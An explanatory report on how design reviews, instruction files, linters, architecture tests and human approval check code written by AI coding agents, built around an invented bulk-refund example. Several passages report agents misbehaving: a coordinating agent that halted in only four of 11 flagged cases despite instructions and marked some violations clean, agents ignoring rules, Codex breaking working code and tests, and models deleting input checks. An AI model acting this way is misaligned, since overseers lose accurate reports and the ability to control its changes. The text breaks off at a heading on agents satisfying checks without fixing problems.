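# Design reviews, linters, tests and human approval as checks on code written by AI agents

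## How software changes are checked, and what agents alter

Before a software team releases a change, colleagues read the plan, programs examine the code, tests run it, and a second developer reads it and decides whether to approve it. Teams developed these checks for code written by people. Since early 2025, a growing share of code has come from coding agents. These are AI systems that edit code, run commands and tests, and submit changes with little or no human typing. Teams now rely on the same checks to keep agents' mistakes out of working products.

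### From request to release

Most organisations develop software in some version of six stages: planning, design, building, testing, deployment and maintenance. This list comes from *The AI-Native SDLC playbook* (SDLC stands for software development life cycle) by Anthropic, an AI company that sells the coding agent Claude Code. Traditionally, each stage has its own owner. Product managers write the requirements, architects turn them into designs, engineers build the software, testers verify it, a release team ships it, and operations staff monitor it once it is running.

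An invented example shows in more detail how a single change passes through those stages. An online shop's support staff can refund only one order at a time, and their manager asks for a way to refund hundreds at once when a product turns out to be faulty.

The work starts with a design document, a written account of what the team will build, how and why. For a larger change, experienced engineers also hold an architecture review to examine how the plan fits the whole system. They might ask whether bulk refunds belong in the existing payment service or in a new component. Both steps depend on people's judgement, and teams often skip them for small changes.

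A developer then writes the change in a separate copy of the code, so that unfinished work doesn't affect anyone else, and opens a pull request, which is a proposed code change submitted for checks and approval before it joins the shared code. (Meta calls this a diff.) Opening the pull request starts continuous integration, the system that builds the software and runs automatic checks on every proposed change.

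Some of those checks use static analysis, which examines code without running it. A linter is a static analyser that enforces coding rules, such as a ban on unused variables. An architecture test checks that parts of the code depend on each other only in permitted ways. Other checks run the code and compare the result with the expected one. A unit test runs one component alone, such as the function that calculates a refund. An integration test runs several components together, such as the refund screen, the payment service and a trial database. Someone has to write the rules and tests, but they then run automatically, usually in minutes.

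Code review comes next or happens at the same time. Someone other than the author reads the pull request and comments on it, approves it or rejects it. Reviewers have traditionally been people, but many teams now add an automated reviewer, an AI system that comments on the pull request or approves it. The team also sets merge gates, which are the checks and approvals a pull request needs before anyone can merge it into the shared code. Teams commonly require passing tests and one human approval. Once a pull request passes these gates, someone can merge it with a click, or it merges automatically.

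Many teams then release in stages. The shop might let three support staff issue bulk refunds for a week and watch for errors and complaints before releasing the feature to everyone. Software can widen the release step by step and withdraw it when error counts pass a set limit. People still choose the limit and interpret signals that aren't counted automatically. If the change proves bad, the team reverts it. The revert rate, the share of merged changes that teams later undo, is a rough sign of quality.

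### From inspection meetings to pull requests

Systematic review of code by colleagues goes back to formal inspection, which Michael Fagan developed at IBM in the 1970s. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes inspection as an intensive process in which everyone took part at the same time, with structured meetings and fixed roles such as moderator and reviewer. Modern code review dropped the meeting, so reviewers open the change in a web tool when it suits them and comment on particular lines, and the author answers or revises. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026), this lighter form now dominates in open-source projects and industry.

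Code review does more than find defects. Newman and colleagues list knowledge transfer, team awareness and shared ownership of the code among its goals, and Agarwal and colleagues add governance and the training of newcomers. Whoever reviews the refund change learns how refunds work, so two people can repair the feature instead of one. A new employee picks up the team's habits from the comments on her first few pull requests. A count of bugs found doesn't measure these benefits, so a team can easily lose them without noticing.

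Review also has a known limit because it is tiring and depends on the reviewer's attention. Even before agents wrote code, the size of a change and how widely its edits were spread across files affected both the load on reviewers and the number of defects they found.

### How much code agents now write

GitHub, the largest site where developers store and share code, found in its yearly activity report, *Octoverse* (2026), that more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026 began as an agent's first draft, up from 17% in March, as reported in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started With an Agent's First Draft* (2026). That was 110 million such pull requests in one month, about six times the March number. GitHub linked the rise, which sped up around June, to better models, wider agent tools and more agents running in the cloud, without singling out one cause.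 Merged pull requests of all kinds grew about fourfold in a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU cores* (2026), so the growth extends well beyond proposals that teams reject.

*Agentic Much?* (2026) estimated that between 16% and 23% of 129,134 GitHub projects had adopted coding agents only months after such agents first appeared. It based the estimate on traces that agents leave in a project's history, such as a line naming the agent as co-author. A project counts as an adopter even if an agent wrote very little of its code.

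Individual companies report higher shares. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026, up from low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic concedes that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, with engineers still approving it, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). The same article cites a survey by Sonar, a maker of code-analysis tools, in which 1,149 respondents estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025.

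These percentages measure different things. GitHub counts pull requests, Anthropic counts merged code, and Sonar's respondents estimated how much of their code was AI-generated or "assisted", which is a broad term. The share of AI-written code may also be becoming less useful as a measure. Fraga (2026), in *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz sentido*, reported that by October 2026 Pichai considered it no longer relevant at Google, which now tracks productivity and quality. The figures still establish that agent-written code is now normal at some large companies.

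### Three assumptions behind the checks

According to Anthropic's playbook, the controls in the traditional process "assume every step is performed by humans". The most important assumptions are that writing code is slow, that the author understands the code, and that colleagues can ask the author about it.

When people wrote all the code, reviewing a change took much less time than writing it. A colleague could spend an hour reading what had taken three days to write, and a security team could meet once a fortnight without falling behind. An agent can finish the same change in hours or less, but a careful reading takes as long as it did before. Anthropic says that a security team sized for human output will either build up a backlog or let code ship without enough review. Anthropic sells a remedy for this problem, but there is also outside evidence for it. *Artificial Intelligence in the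 Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) estimates the effect of AI coding tools using 300 million recorded work events from 718 firms and the different dates at which firms adopted the tools. Agents raised coding productivity, but only part of the gain reached finished software. Reviews took longer, a larger share of code updates needed revision, and reviewers left more comments. Teams therefore face more work per change as well as more changes. The estimate assumes that early and late adopters would otherwise have followed similar trends, which is plausible here but hard to prove. The findings do fit Newman and colleagues' account of a mid-sized company that ordered a doubling of output with AI and saw its review load rise to match.

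When a developer writes code by hand, at least one person has thought about it. To write the lines that send a refund, she has to decide what should happen if the payment company does not answer, or at least has a good chance of noticing that she has not decided. Review then adds a second person's understanding to hers. With an agent, the developer describes the result she wants and can submit the code without reading it, so the reviewer may be the first person to look at it closely. Developers have always copied in code that they half understood, so the change is only one of degree, but reviewers notice the difference. In a survey of Microsoft developers by Newman and colleagues, 49% said that authors were more often unable to explain or justify a change than before AI-assisted coding, and 26% said less often.

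Reviewers also ask questions, such as "Why do we retry here?", that need an answer from someone who remembers the reason. An agent's working session usually ends soon after it submits the change. The developer can ask in a new session, but the agent will then answer from rereading the code and any notes left by the first session, so its explanation may be sensible without being the actual reason. Corrections don't carry over to new sessions either, unless someone writes them into a file that the agent reads at the start of each one. A colleague who is told once that the shop never stores card numbers will probably remember it, but an agent needs the rule in that file. Anthropic advises teams to add a correction to the file once the agent has made the same mistake twice.

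The developer who gave the agent its task could count as the author of the pull request or as its first reviewer. In a study of public GitHub projects, Agarwal and colleagues found that for 40.1% of agent pull requests, the only person who had looked at the change was the developer who had invoked the agent. The corresponding share for human pull requests was 21.5%. If that developer counts as an independent reviewer, however, agent pull requests appear to get more independent review than human ones. Any rule that requires approval from "someone other than the author" has the same ambiguity.

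### The bulk-refund change, written by an agent

Suppose the shop's support manager sends her request to a coding agent. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) describes the usual sequence, in which the agent breaks the plain-language description into smaller tasks, generates code, creates and runs tests, analyses and fixes bugs, and prepares a pull request. The shop's agent finishes in under an hour. Its change would give support staff a new screen where they tick the orders and press one button. The payment service would then send each refund to the outside company that handles the shop's card payments. The pull request has a clear description and passes the agent's own tests, but it has four faults.

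The code for a new screen reads the payments database directly. At this company, only the payment service may do that, and screens must go through it. The new screen works today but will break when somebody reorganises the database, and in the meantime it bypasses whatever access limits the service applies.

(b) The code silently ignores an error. When the card company refuses a refund, perhaps because the customer's account has closed, the program catches the error and moves on to the next order. Staff see a message that the whole batch has gone through, but the customer gets no money.

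(c) A retry after a timeout can pay a refund twice. If the card company does not reply within ten seconds, the agent's code sends the refund again, even though the company may have already paid and just replied late. The usual protection is to attach the same unique reference to both attempts, so that the company can recognise the repeat and pay only once, but the agent's code does not attach one.

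(d) The change breaks an unwritten rule. At this shop, the finance department must approve any refund above 1,000 euros. Nobody put the rule in a document or in the code, because staff handled refunds one by one and messaged finance before paying a large one. The new screen pays large refunds without that approval. The agent worked from the manager's request and the code, neither of which contained the rule. A developer who had been at the shop for a few years would probably have known it.

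## Design documents and architecture reviews before the code is written

The agent in the refund example went straight from a manager's request to finished code. A developer doing the same work by hand would often first write down what she planned to build, so that colleagues could object before she wrote any code.

### What teams write down and decide

A design document for bulk refunds might be three pages long. It would state the problem, what the change will and won't cover, and how the new screen, the payment service and the card company will work together. It would also describe the alternatives the author rejected, the risks, and how the team will test and release the feature. The developer who will build the change usually writes the document, and colleagues comment on it in the margins.

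If the change touches several parts of the system, the author also takes the document to an architecture review. At the shop, the reviewers might be the engineer responsible for the payment service, someone from security and a senior engineer who knows how the databases connect. They would ask who may issue bulk refunds, what happens when the card company doesn't answer, and whether the screen needs its own access to payment data. They then approve the design, approve it subject to certain changes, or ask for a different one. Some companies hold a regular meeting for these reviews, while others do them entirely in written comments.

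Teams use architecture decision records for decisions that outlast the change that prompted them. Each record is usually a page or less and covers one decision, its circumstances, the alternatives and the consequences. If the shop had a record titled "Screens reach payment data only through the payment service", a newcomer could learn the rule and the reason for it. In *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, Abdo and Brom (2026) adapted the format for work with agents and added a review trigger, an observable event that should make the team reconsider the decision. Vendict, a small software company whose process appears in LeadDev's *Your SDLC is your context engineering* (2026), keeps its earlier reasoning available by never deleting a record. When the team changes its mind, it writes a new record that supersedes the old one.

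### The same steps with a coding agent

Agents can draft such documents in minutes, and many developers now have them do so before any coding starts. This practice is called spec-driven development, after the specification, or spec, which describes what the software must do. In *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found spec files in more than 73,000 public GitHub projects, and 92% of the files first appeared in 2026.

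Anthropic's playbook describes one version in detail. Applied to the refund change, it would go like this:

1. The support manager describes her problem to the agent in her own words. The agent asks about scope, users and constraints and writes up a short statement of intent, which she corrects.
2. The product owner, who decides what the product should do, accepts the statement. The agent expands it into a spec, applies the company's written security and design policies, and flags anything it can't reconcile with them. The product owner reviews the result and settles the flagged points with whoever owns each policy.
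3. An engineer gives the spec to the agent in "plan mode", in which the agent can read the code but can't change it. The agent proposes a plan that names the files it will change, the order of work and the tests that will prove the result.
4. The engineer asks what the plan could break, which step is riskiest and which options the agent passed over. They revise the plan until an engineer who never saw the conversation could build from it. The engineer approves routine plans, and a technical lead or architect approves riskier ones.
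5. The agent writes the code. The approved plan stays in the project's files so that a reviewer can compare the finished change with it. If the work has to depart from the plan, the plan changes too.

Vendict asks for a spec and a plan only when a change involves real design choices. Product staff review the spec and engineers review the plan, so that arguments about what the feature should do stay separate from arguments about how to build it.

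Plan review would have caught some of the faults in the refund change. Any reviewer who knew the rule would spot the forbidden shortcut in a plan with the line "refund screen: query the payments database". Review would be less certain to catch the double payment. The line "Retry after ten seconds" could prompt a reviewer to ask whether a retry can pay twice, but the plan might not mention retries. Ignoring the card company's refusal takes only two or three lines of code, and few plans are that detailed. The plan would omit the finance department's approval of large refunds, and only someone who already knew that rule could notice it was missing.

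### What plan review saves and what it misses

A plan is easier to review than code because it is shorter, and easier to change because nobody has built anything on it yet. The refund plan might fit on a page, while the code could run to a thousand lines. If the reviewer objects to the database query at the planning stage, the engineer changes one line. If the objection comes after the code is written, the screen and its tests have to be rewritten and everything read again. Agreeing on the plan may also make the later code review easier, because the reviewer knows what to expect. One developer quoted in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) had the impression that code based on their own specification was "a lot less effort to review".

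There is firmer evidence that written guidance changes the code. *Specification Before Generation* (2026) tested five models from different companies on 50 programming tasks, with and without a 267-word specification. The tasks involved money, time, access rights and idempotency, which means that repeating a request has no further effect. The shop's refund retry lacks this property. With the specification, every model produced fewer of the defects under study, and the weakest models improved most. Because all 50 tasks used the same specification, the result supports general guidance more than it supports plans for particular features.

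A faulty plan can do harm. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) argues that people should review the specification instead of the generated code, but concedes that an error in the specification passes into every program generated from it. At Vendict, almost every critical issue in the first month came from the specification or from careless planning, according to LeadDev. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) found that a poor plan lowered success more than having no plan across 21,120 bug-fixing runs. Their "plan" was a general routine (find the bug, reproduce it, fix it, check the fix) rather than a design, and the models were fairly weak by late-2026 standards.

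Plan review also works only if somebody reads the plan. Agarwal and colleagues interviewed 21 practitioners about spec-driven development. Thirteen used the tools but hadn't built one, and most of those 13 read specs only in part or had another agent review them. Those who read specs in full usually worked where product managers and senior engineers reviewed them together. In 266 active public projects, 98.3% of the spec files with a recorded history had a single author, and bots wrote 68.5% of the comments on particular lines. The visible record shows little human review, though people may have discussed the specs elsewhere. Most interviewees found agents more reliable with specs, but they couldn't separate this from the improvement in models over the same period. They also said planning and review took more work, and they commonly skipped specs for small tasks and bug fixes.

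Some teams now discuss design less before coding. In the Microsoft survey by Newman and colleagues, 44% of respondents agreed that authors discuss design with them less in advance than they used to, and 20% disagreed. Interviewees said that AI makes it quick to try out a design, so some teams review the design and the code together in one pull request. Reviewers can learn things from a working prototype that they couldn't learn from a document. But they then see the design only after the code exists, when objecting means more rework and is probably more awkward.

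Approving a plan doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. Abdo and Brom studied nine pieces of their own work with Claude Code, which included software, books and research. A person approved each document before the next stage began, and each task listed the files the agent was allowed to change. After every batch of tasks, a coordinating agent compared the changed files with these lists. It recorded undeclared changes in 11 of 247 checks but stopped in only four of those cases, although its instructions required it to stop every time. It also recorded some other undeclared changes as clean. Most of the 11 cases came from the researchers' own requests during the work or from other software on the machine, so the agents doing the tasks mostly kept to their files. The check was weak because the agent running it also decided whether to act on the result. Comparing file lists also can't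 show whether the code inside a permitted file follows the plan.

Written limits are still worth having. In a pilot by Qu and colleagues that Abdo and Brom cite, an agent never went beyond its task when the request ended with a statement of what was in and out of scope, but did so in 17.1% of runs without that statement.

### Instruction files

A plan covers one change, while rules that apply to every change go into an instruction file, which the agent reads at the start of each session. The most widely shared format is AGENTS.md, which more than 60,000 public projects had adopted by early 2026. Claude Code reads a file called CLAUDE.md.

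Anthropic advises teams to keep the file under a page and to include only what a new colleague would need on the first day, plus corrections of repeated mistakes. Its example for a payments service lists the commands that build and test the software, forbids a number format that can cause rounding errors in amounts of money, and requires integration tests. The shop could have added "Screens must get payment data through the payment service" and "Finance must approve refunds above 1,000 euros".

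Studies of whether these files improve agents' work at first seem to conflict. In *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's agent Codex recreate 124 small pull requests from ten projects, once with and once without the project's AGENTS.md. With the file, the median run time was 70 seconds instead of 99, and the model's median text output was 16.6% lower. The researchers checked a sample of the results to rule out empty or aborted work but did not test whether the code was correct.

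In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether instruction files help agents write correct code. They gave four agents 138 new tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written such files, along with 300 tasks from an established benchmark. A task counted as solved if the code passed tests that the agent hadn't seen. Files written by developers raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, and files generated by the agents lowered it by 0.5% to 2%. None of these differences was statistically significant. The generated files raised the cost of a run by 20% to 23%, and the developers' files raised it by up to 19%, largely because the agents explored and tested more. Project overviews, which are common in these files, did not help agents find the relevant code sooner.

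*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) compared Claude Code and Codex on 17 tasks in 288 runs and also found no measurable effect on correctness. Claude Code solved 53.3% of its attempts without the instruction file and 55.6% with it, while Codex went from 58.8% to 56.9%. With so few tasks, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The near-misses are more informative, because those agents failed through programming mistakes rather than for lack of a fact the file could have supplied. In one project, though, the file warned that the full set of tests took over 20 minutes, and Claude Code then ran the full set less often and finished about 24% sooner. Instruction files may therefore save time when they contain something that is slow to find out, which would partly explain why Lulla and colleagues found faster runs and Gloaguen and colleagues found more expensive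 ones.

None of this settles whether the shop should write down its two rules. The experiments that measured success counted passing tests, and a refund screen that reads the database directly can pass every test of what it does. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compared public projects before and after they adopted agents. Among projects whose first AI tool was an agent, a measure of how hard the code is to follow rose by 53% in those without instructions or other AI settings stored alongside the code, and by 27% in those with them. Teams that write such files may be more careful in general, and the paper presents the link as a hypothesis. A short file of rules that an agent couldn't work out from the code seems worth the small effort, though a long description of the project probably isn't.

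### Rules that agents ignore and rules that go out of date

Agents do not always follow written rules. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) took instructions from real projects and generated a small program for each to check whether agents' later changes complied. They could check 2,053 instructions. Agents followed 54.4% of them in every relevant change and 37.3% in none. Agents complied less with instructions about architecture than with most other kinds, averaging 38.2%, though there were only 40 such instructions.

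These figures are rough because about a quarter of the instructions had only one relevant change to check, and in a manual sample only 71% of the checking programs tested the instruction correctly. Some of the apparent violations are therefore measurement errors. Gloaguen and colleagues had found that agents followed instructions well, but they looked mostly at whether agents used the tools named in a file, which is an easy kind of instruction to follow. Instructions are harder to follow when they go against what the model would do anyway. *Harness-IF* (2026) tested 12 models on 256 rules, and every model did worse on rules of this kind.

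The opposite problem arises when a rule is out of date and the agent follows it. Teams rarely maintain these files. Across 441 company projects, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that 73.8% of files that configure AI tools had never changed after they were added. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and all the existing code used another. Agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex changed working code to fit the outdated file in 20 of its 80 runs, and 17 of those 20 left the project's original tests failing.

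Xu and Wu suggest that this happens because the file reaches the model as an instruction, while the code reaches it as tool output, which models learn to give lower priority. Adding one sentence that told agents to follow the existing code when it conflicted with the file, and to report the conflict, raised the share of choices that matched the code from 4.2% to 91.4%. However, in every test project the file was wrong and the code was right. If a team has just banned an old pattern, its file is correct but it still has plenty of outdated code, so the same sentence could lead its agents to keep copying the old pattern.

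Outdated commands and file locations do less visible damage. Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues studied three real examples in 732 runs in *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026). One instruction file gave the old location of a test folder that had moved. Agents used that location in 78 of 80 runs. With one of the two models, the agent's first check of its fix ran no tests in 19 of 40 runs. The agents nearly always noticed, found the right folder and fixed the bug, but none corrected the instruction file, so the next session would have the same problem. Correcting the outdated line removed the wasted work. Deleting it helped less, because the agents then had to work out how to run the tests.

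### OpenAI's documentation for a million lines of code

The best-known attempt to run a whole project on written guidance comes from OpenAI, where a team started from an empty project in late August 2025 and built an internal software product without writing any code by hand. Codex wrote everything, including the tests, the documentation and the first AGENTS.md. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) reports that after five months the project held about a million lines, the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests, and hundreds of people inside OpenAI had used the product. The number of engineers directing the agents grew from three to seven. The team estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken about ten times as long.

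The team first tried putting all its guidance in one large AGENTS.md. The file took up space that the model needed for the task and the code. So many rules were marked as important that agents couldn't identify the ones that mattered. The file soon filled with outdated rules that nobody maintained, and it was hard to check automatically because it was a single block of text.

The team replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that serves as a table of contents for separate documents on subjects such as architecture, product requirements and security. An agent reads this file first and opens only the documents it needs. Small changes get a brief, temporary plan. For complex work, the team stores a fuller plan next to the code, with a log of progress and decisions. It also keeps completed plans and a list of known shortcomings there, so an agent that takes over a feature weeks later can look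 up why an earlier one chose a particular design. An agent might also build on an old plan that the team has abandoned, so Vendict separates documents about the present system from plans for future work.

OpenAI's team uses automatic checks in continuous integration to verify that the documents are current, correctly structured and linked to each other. A separate agent regularly looks for documents that no longer match what the code does and opens pull requests to correct them.

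Lopopolo's account shows that a small team can produce and run a large product this way, but it is much weaker evidence of the product's quality, because it includes no figures for defects or failed changes and no comparison with a team that worked differently. In *Harness Engineering*, Böckeler (2026), an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, points out that the measures Lopopolo describes concern how maintainable the code is, and that he doesn't explain how the team verified that the product does what it should. She also notes that OpenAI has an interest in people believing that AI can maintain code, and doubts that adding such a system to an older, less orderly project would always be worth the effort. Lopopolo writes that the team doesn't yet know how well the structure will hold up over years.

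His most useful observation for other teams may be that, in effect, whatever an agent can't reach while working "doesn't exist". That includes chat messages, documents stored elsewhere and anything people know but have never written down. The shop's finance rule is an example. An agent that asked the support manager about constraints might have learned of it, but she may never have handled a large refund, and experienced staff often follow such rules without thinking of them as rules. Asking someone from finance to review the spec would have been more likely to reveal it. OpenAI's team found many of its own gaps only when an agent struggled or failed. The engineers then asked what had been missing and had Codex add it to the project. When a written rule wasn't enough, they turned it into an automatic check.

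## Linters, static analysis and architecture tests

*Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* (2026) found that agents ignored 67% of explicit instructions about logging (the messages a program records about what it does), and suggested enforcing such rules with linters. Static analysis checks the finished code, so it works whether or not the agent paid attention to the rule.

### How the analysers work

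A linter first parses the code, working out its grammatical structure and storing it as a tree. In the bulk-refund code, one branch would represent the loop over the ticked orders. Inside the loop, a "try" block sends one refund, and its "catch" block runs if sending fails.

Each rule describes a pattern in the tree, such as an empty catch block. The linter compares every part of the tree with every rule and reports each match with the file, the line and the name of the rule. The rule against empty catch blocks would find fault (b), where the program ignores the card company's refusal, but only if the catch block is empty. If the agent had put a line in the block to log the refusal, and the program then carried on, the linter would report nothing, and staff would still be told that the whole batch had gone through.

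A type checker reports code that supplies the wrong kind of value, such as a customer's name where the refund function takes an amount, or that leaves out a required value. If the team had made the payment reference a required value in the shop's refund function, the type checker would have reported the agent's omission in fault (c). But the agent could still have created a new reference for each retry, which would pass the type checker and pay the customer twice.

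Data-flow analysis follows values through the program. Security analysers use it to find paths from where outside data enters to where that data could do damage. Suppose the refund screen has a search box, and the program pastes whatever staff type into a database command. Someone could type text that the database would run as a command. The analyser reports this path unless the text first passes through code that the analyser recognises as making it safe.

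*Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) describes three common static analysis tools. Bandit looks for risky patterns in a Python program's syntax tree, and Semgrep matches patterns written much like the code itself. CodeQL stores the program in a database and traces data from one function to another, which is more thorough but slower.

### False alarms and misses

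No analyser can answer every question about what a program will do. Suppose one could always tell whether a program ever pays the same refund twice. Someone could then take any program that has nothing to do with refunds and add two lines at the end that pay one refund twice. The new program would pay twice only if the original part finished, so the analyser's answer would also reveal whether the original program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine this for every program. The designers of an analyser therefore have to decide whether it reports the cases it can't settle. If it does, developers get false alarms, and if it doesn't, it misses some faults.

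Static analysers often miss insecure code and often flag secure code. Lunghi and colleagues ran Bandit and Semgrep on Python programs that three language models had written. In one set of tasks, between 62% and 87% of the working programs failed a security test, and the two analysers flagged at most 5.6% of those insecure programs. In another set, whose creators had chosen tasks on which analysers raise alerts, the two flagged 80% to 94% of the insecure programs, but between 39% and 52% of the working programs they flagged were secure. A language model judged which programs in the second set were secure, and it agreed only moderately with two human experts, who agreed even less with each other. Tools with better data-flow analysis might do better than Bandit and Semgrep.

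Standard tools also lack the rules of a particular project. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) planted 31 defects in 25 pull requests to ten open-source projects. Most of the defects broke a project's own rules, for example by using code from a forbidden layer or adding a command without the required test. Nine free analysers with standard settings found 8 of the 31. A commercial checker that had the projects' rules found at least part of every defect. Wynter works for the company that develops this checker, but she presents the result only as evidence that knowing a project's rules helps. An off-the-shelf linter would probably miss fault (a) too, because reading a database is not generally wrong. The shop would have to write its own rule to catch it.

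### An architecture test, step by step

OpenAI's team wrote rules of this kind early in its agent-written project. Each business area of the product has six layers, in a fixed order. In the usual meaning of the names, they are:

1. Types: definitions, such as what information makes up a refund
2. Config: settings
3. Repo: code that reads and writes stored data
4. Service: the business rules
5. Runtime: code that starts and runs the services
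6. UI: the screens

Lopopolo writes that code may depend only "forward" through this list, and only in a limited number of permitted ways. This seems to mean that a layer may use those listed before it but never those after it. Anything the whole product shares, such as login or connections to other systems, must come in through a single interface called Providers.

To enforce such a rule, a program gives every file a layer number, usually based on its folder. It then reads each file's import statements, which name the other files it uses, and for each import records the importing layer and the imported layer as a pair. The test fails if any pair isn't on the permitted list.

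Suppose the shop adopts the six layers and allows each layer to use the one directly before it, plus Types and Config. The test would treat four possible imports in the refund change like this:

| Import | Pair | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The refund service uses the payments data code | Service (4), Repo (3) | Allowed |
| The refund screen uses the definition of a refund | UI (6), Types (1) | Allowed |
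| The payments data code uses the refund service | Repo (3), Service (4) | Rejected: uses a later layer |
| The refund screen uses the payments data code | UI (6), Repo (3) | Rejected: skips Runtime and Service |

The last row is fault (a). The shop needs the ban on skipping layers to catch it, because going from layer 6 to layer 3 follows the layer order. If the agent had made the screen open its own connection to the database, the test would have caught that under the Providers rule.

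Teams can use existing tools for much of this, such as ArchUnit for Java or Sheriff for the web framework Angular.

### The repair loop

When a person breaks a rule, the linter's report usually goes back to that person. With an agent, the report can go straight back to the agent, which tries again before anyone else sees the code. Angular Architects' *AI-Assisted Coding* describes a typical arrangement:

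1. The agent writes the code and signals that it has finished.
2. This triggers a script that runs the linter and the architecture tests. Slower checks, such as the full build, run only for larger changes or before a merge.
3. If a check fails, the script sends the error message to the agent as its next task.
4. The agent changes the code and the script runs again. A limit of three repeats stops the agent from going round in circles.

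OpenAI's team writes its linter messages as repair instructions, because the text goes directly into what the agent reads next. "UI may not import Repo" would be enough for a developer who knows the system. For an agent, the shop's message might be "Screens can't read payment data directly. Get it from the payment service, and add a function there if none fits." The agent then receives the rule when it needs it, and the rule takes up no space in the instruction file.

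OpenAI's custom linters also enforce a standard format for logs, naming rules, a maximum file size and some reliability requirements. The team enforces boundaries strictly but lets agents choose how to write the code within them. For example, agents must check the structure of data when it enters the system, but they can choose which tool to use.

Linters don't catch every poor coding pattern, and agents copy the ones they find in existing code. OpenAI's engineers at first spent every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop". They couldn't keep up, so they wrote a set of "golden principles" into the project. One is to use shared helper code instead of writing a new version each time, and another is never to guess the structure of incoming data. Agents now regularly search the code for violations of these principles, update a quality grade for each part of the product and open small pull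 requests with corrections. According to Lopopolo, people can review most of these pull requests in under a minute, and the changes then merge automatically.

Adding such controls is easier in a new project. Böckeler compares adding them to an old one with running an analyser for the first time and "drowning in alerts". In *ContextCov*, Sharma (2026) used AI to generate 788 checks from the documented rules of 12 established open-source projects, and the checks reported 5,435 possible violations in the existing code. Teams often deal with such a backlog by applying new rules only to the lines a pull request changes.

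### Fault rates before and after feedback

Wynter's experiment gives the most direct evidence on current coding agents. Three Claude models tried to repair the faulty pull requests, each five times without the checker's findings and five times with them. The findings gave the location of each violation and the goal of the repair. A repair counted only if the code still built and kept its feature. The findings raised the success rate from 26% to 69% for the smallest model, from 46% to 90% for the medium one and from 45% to 93% for the largest. With the findings, the medium model succeeded twice as often as the largest model did without them, at about a fifth of the cost.

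The checker's findings helped most with rules that the agents couldn't work out from the code. The checker may also have prevented needless changes. When agents without it reviewed five correct pull requests, they changed the code in 66 of 75 runs and removed the new feature in five of those. Agents with the checker, which reported nothing to fix, never changed the code. Part of the difference comes from the instructions, because agents without the checker were told to review the whole change and the others were told only to fix reported findings.

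Sharma compared written rules with automatic checks on 300 bug-fixing tasks. With the written rules alone, 67.0% of the agent's changes had no violations. This rose to 88.3% when the agent also received the results of the checks, but fell to 50.3% with feedback from a second language model. The comparison favours the checks because they both supplied the feedback and scored the results, but the agent also fixed slightly more of the bugs with their feedback, 57.3% instead of 53.0%.

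Security results depend heavily on how flaws are counted. In *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop*, Blyth, Licorish and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o revise short Python programs up to ten times using reports from Bandit and the general linter Pylint. The share of programs with a security flaw fell from over 40% to about 14%, and the share with reliability warnings fell from over half to between 11% and 22%. About 5% of the revisions introduced new security flaws. But Bandit both guided the security repairs and counted the remaining flaws, so the study can't measure how many it missed.

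Lunghi and colleagues measured security separately from analyser alerts. On the tasks chosen to trigger alerts, they tested four ways of giving analyser feedback to three models. All 12 combinations produced significantly more working programs with no alerts, but only two produced significantly more programs that both worked and were secure. Both involved DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the strongest model tested. With one method, the share of its programs that were secure rose from 54.3% to 77.6%, while the share that worked fell from 96.3% to 82.2%. Asking the model to criticise its own code without an analyser gave nearly the same overall result, but the model had to generate about ten times as much text.

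Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, found the same pattern after reviewing 628 studies and rerunning ten techniques. Kadam compared each technique with a simple alternative, which was to generate several versions of a program with the same number of model calls and keep the best. The analyser loop beat this alternative only on the analyser's own count of issues.

Analyser checks can also miss new faults. Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, had a small model, GPT-5-Nano, make ten rounds of changes to each of 24 short programs. Without safeguards, the number of serious vulnerabilities Semgrep detected rose in 11.5% of runs. Rejecting any change that added a vulnerability Semgrep could detect reduced that figure to zero. But a separate language model that reviewed the code found more hidden security problems at the end than at the start in 20.8% of these runs, compared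 with 12.5% of runs without safeguards.

The hidden problems included missing protections. A model deleted the function that checked user input when asked to simplify some code, and replaced specific error handling with an empty block when asked to make a program faster. The second change resembles fault (b), which the Semgrep rules in use had no pattern for. Chen and colleagues suggest that models may treat a clean scan as proof of safety and attempt bigger changes, but they didn't test this. The language-model reviewer also makes mistakes, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

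These experiments support automatic checks most strongly for specific project rules, such as the ban on screens reading the payments database. They support general security alerts less strongly, especially with less capable models.

### How agents satisfy a check without fixing the problem

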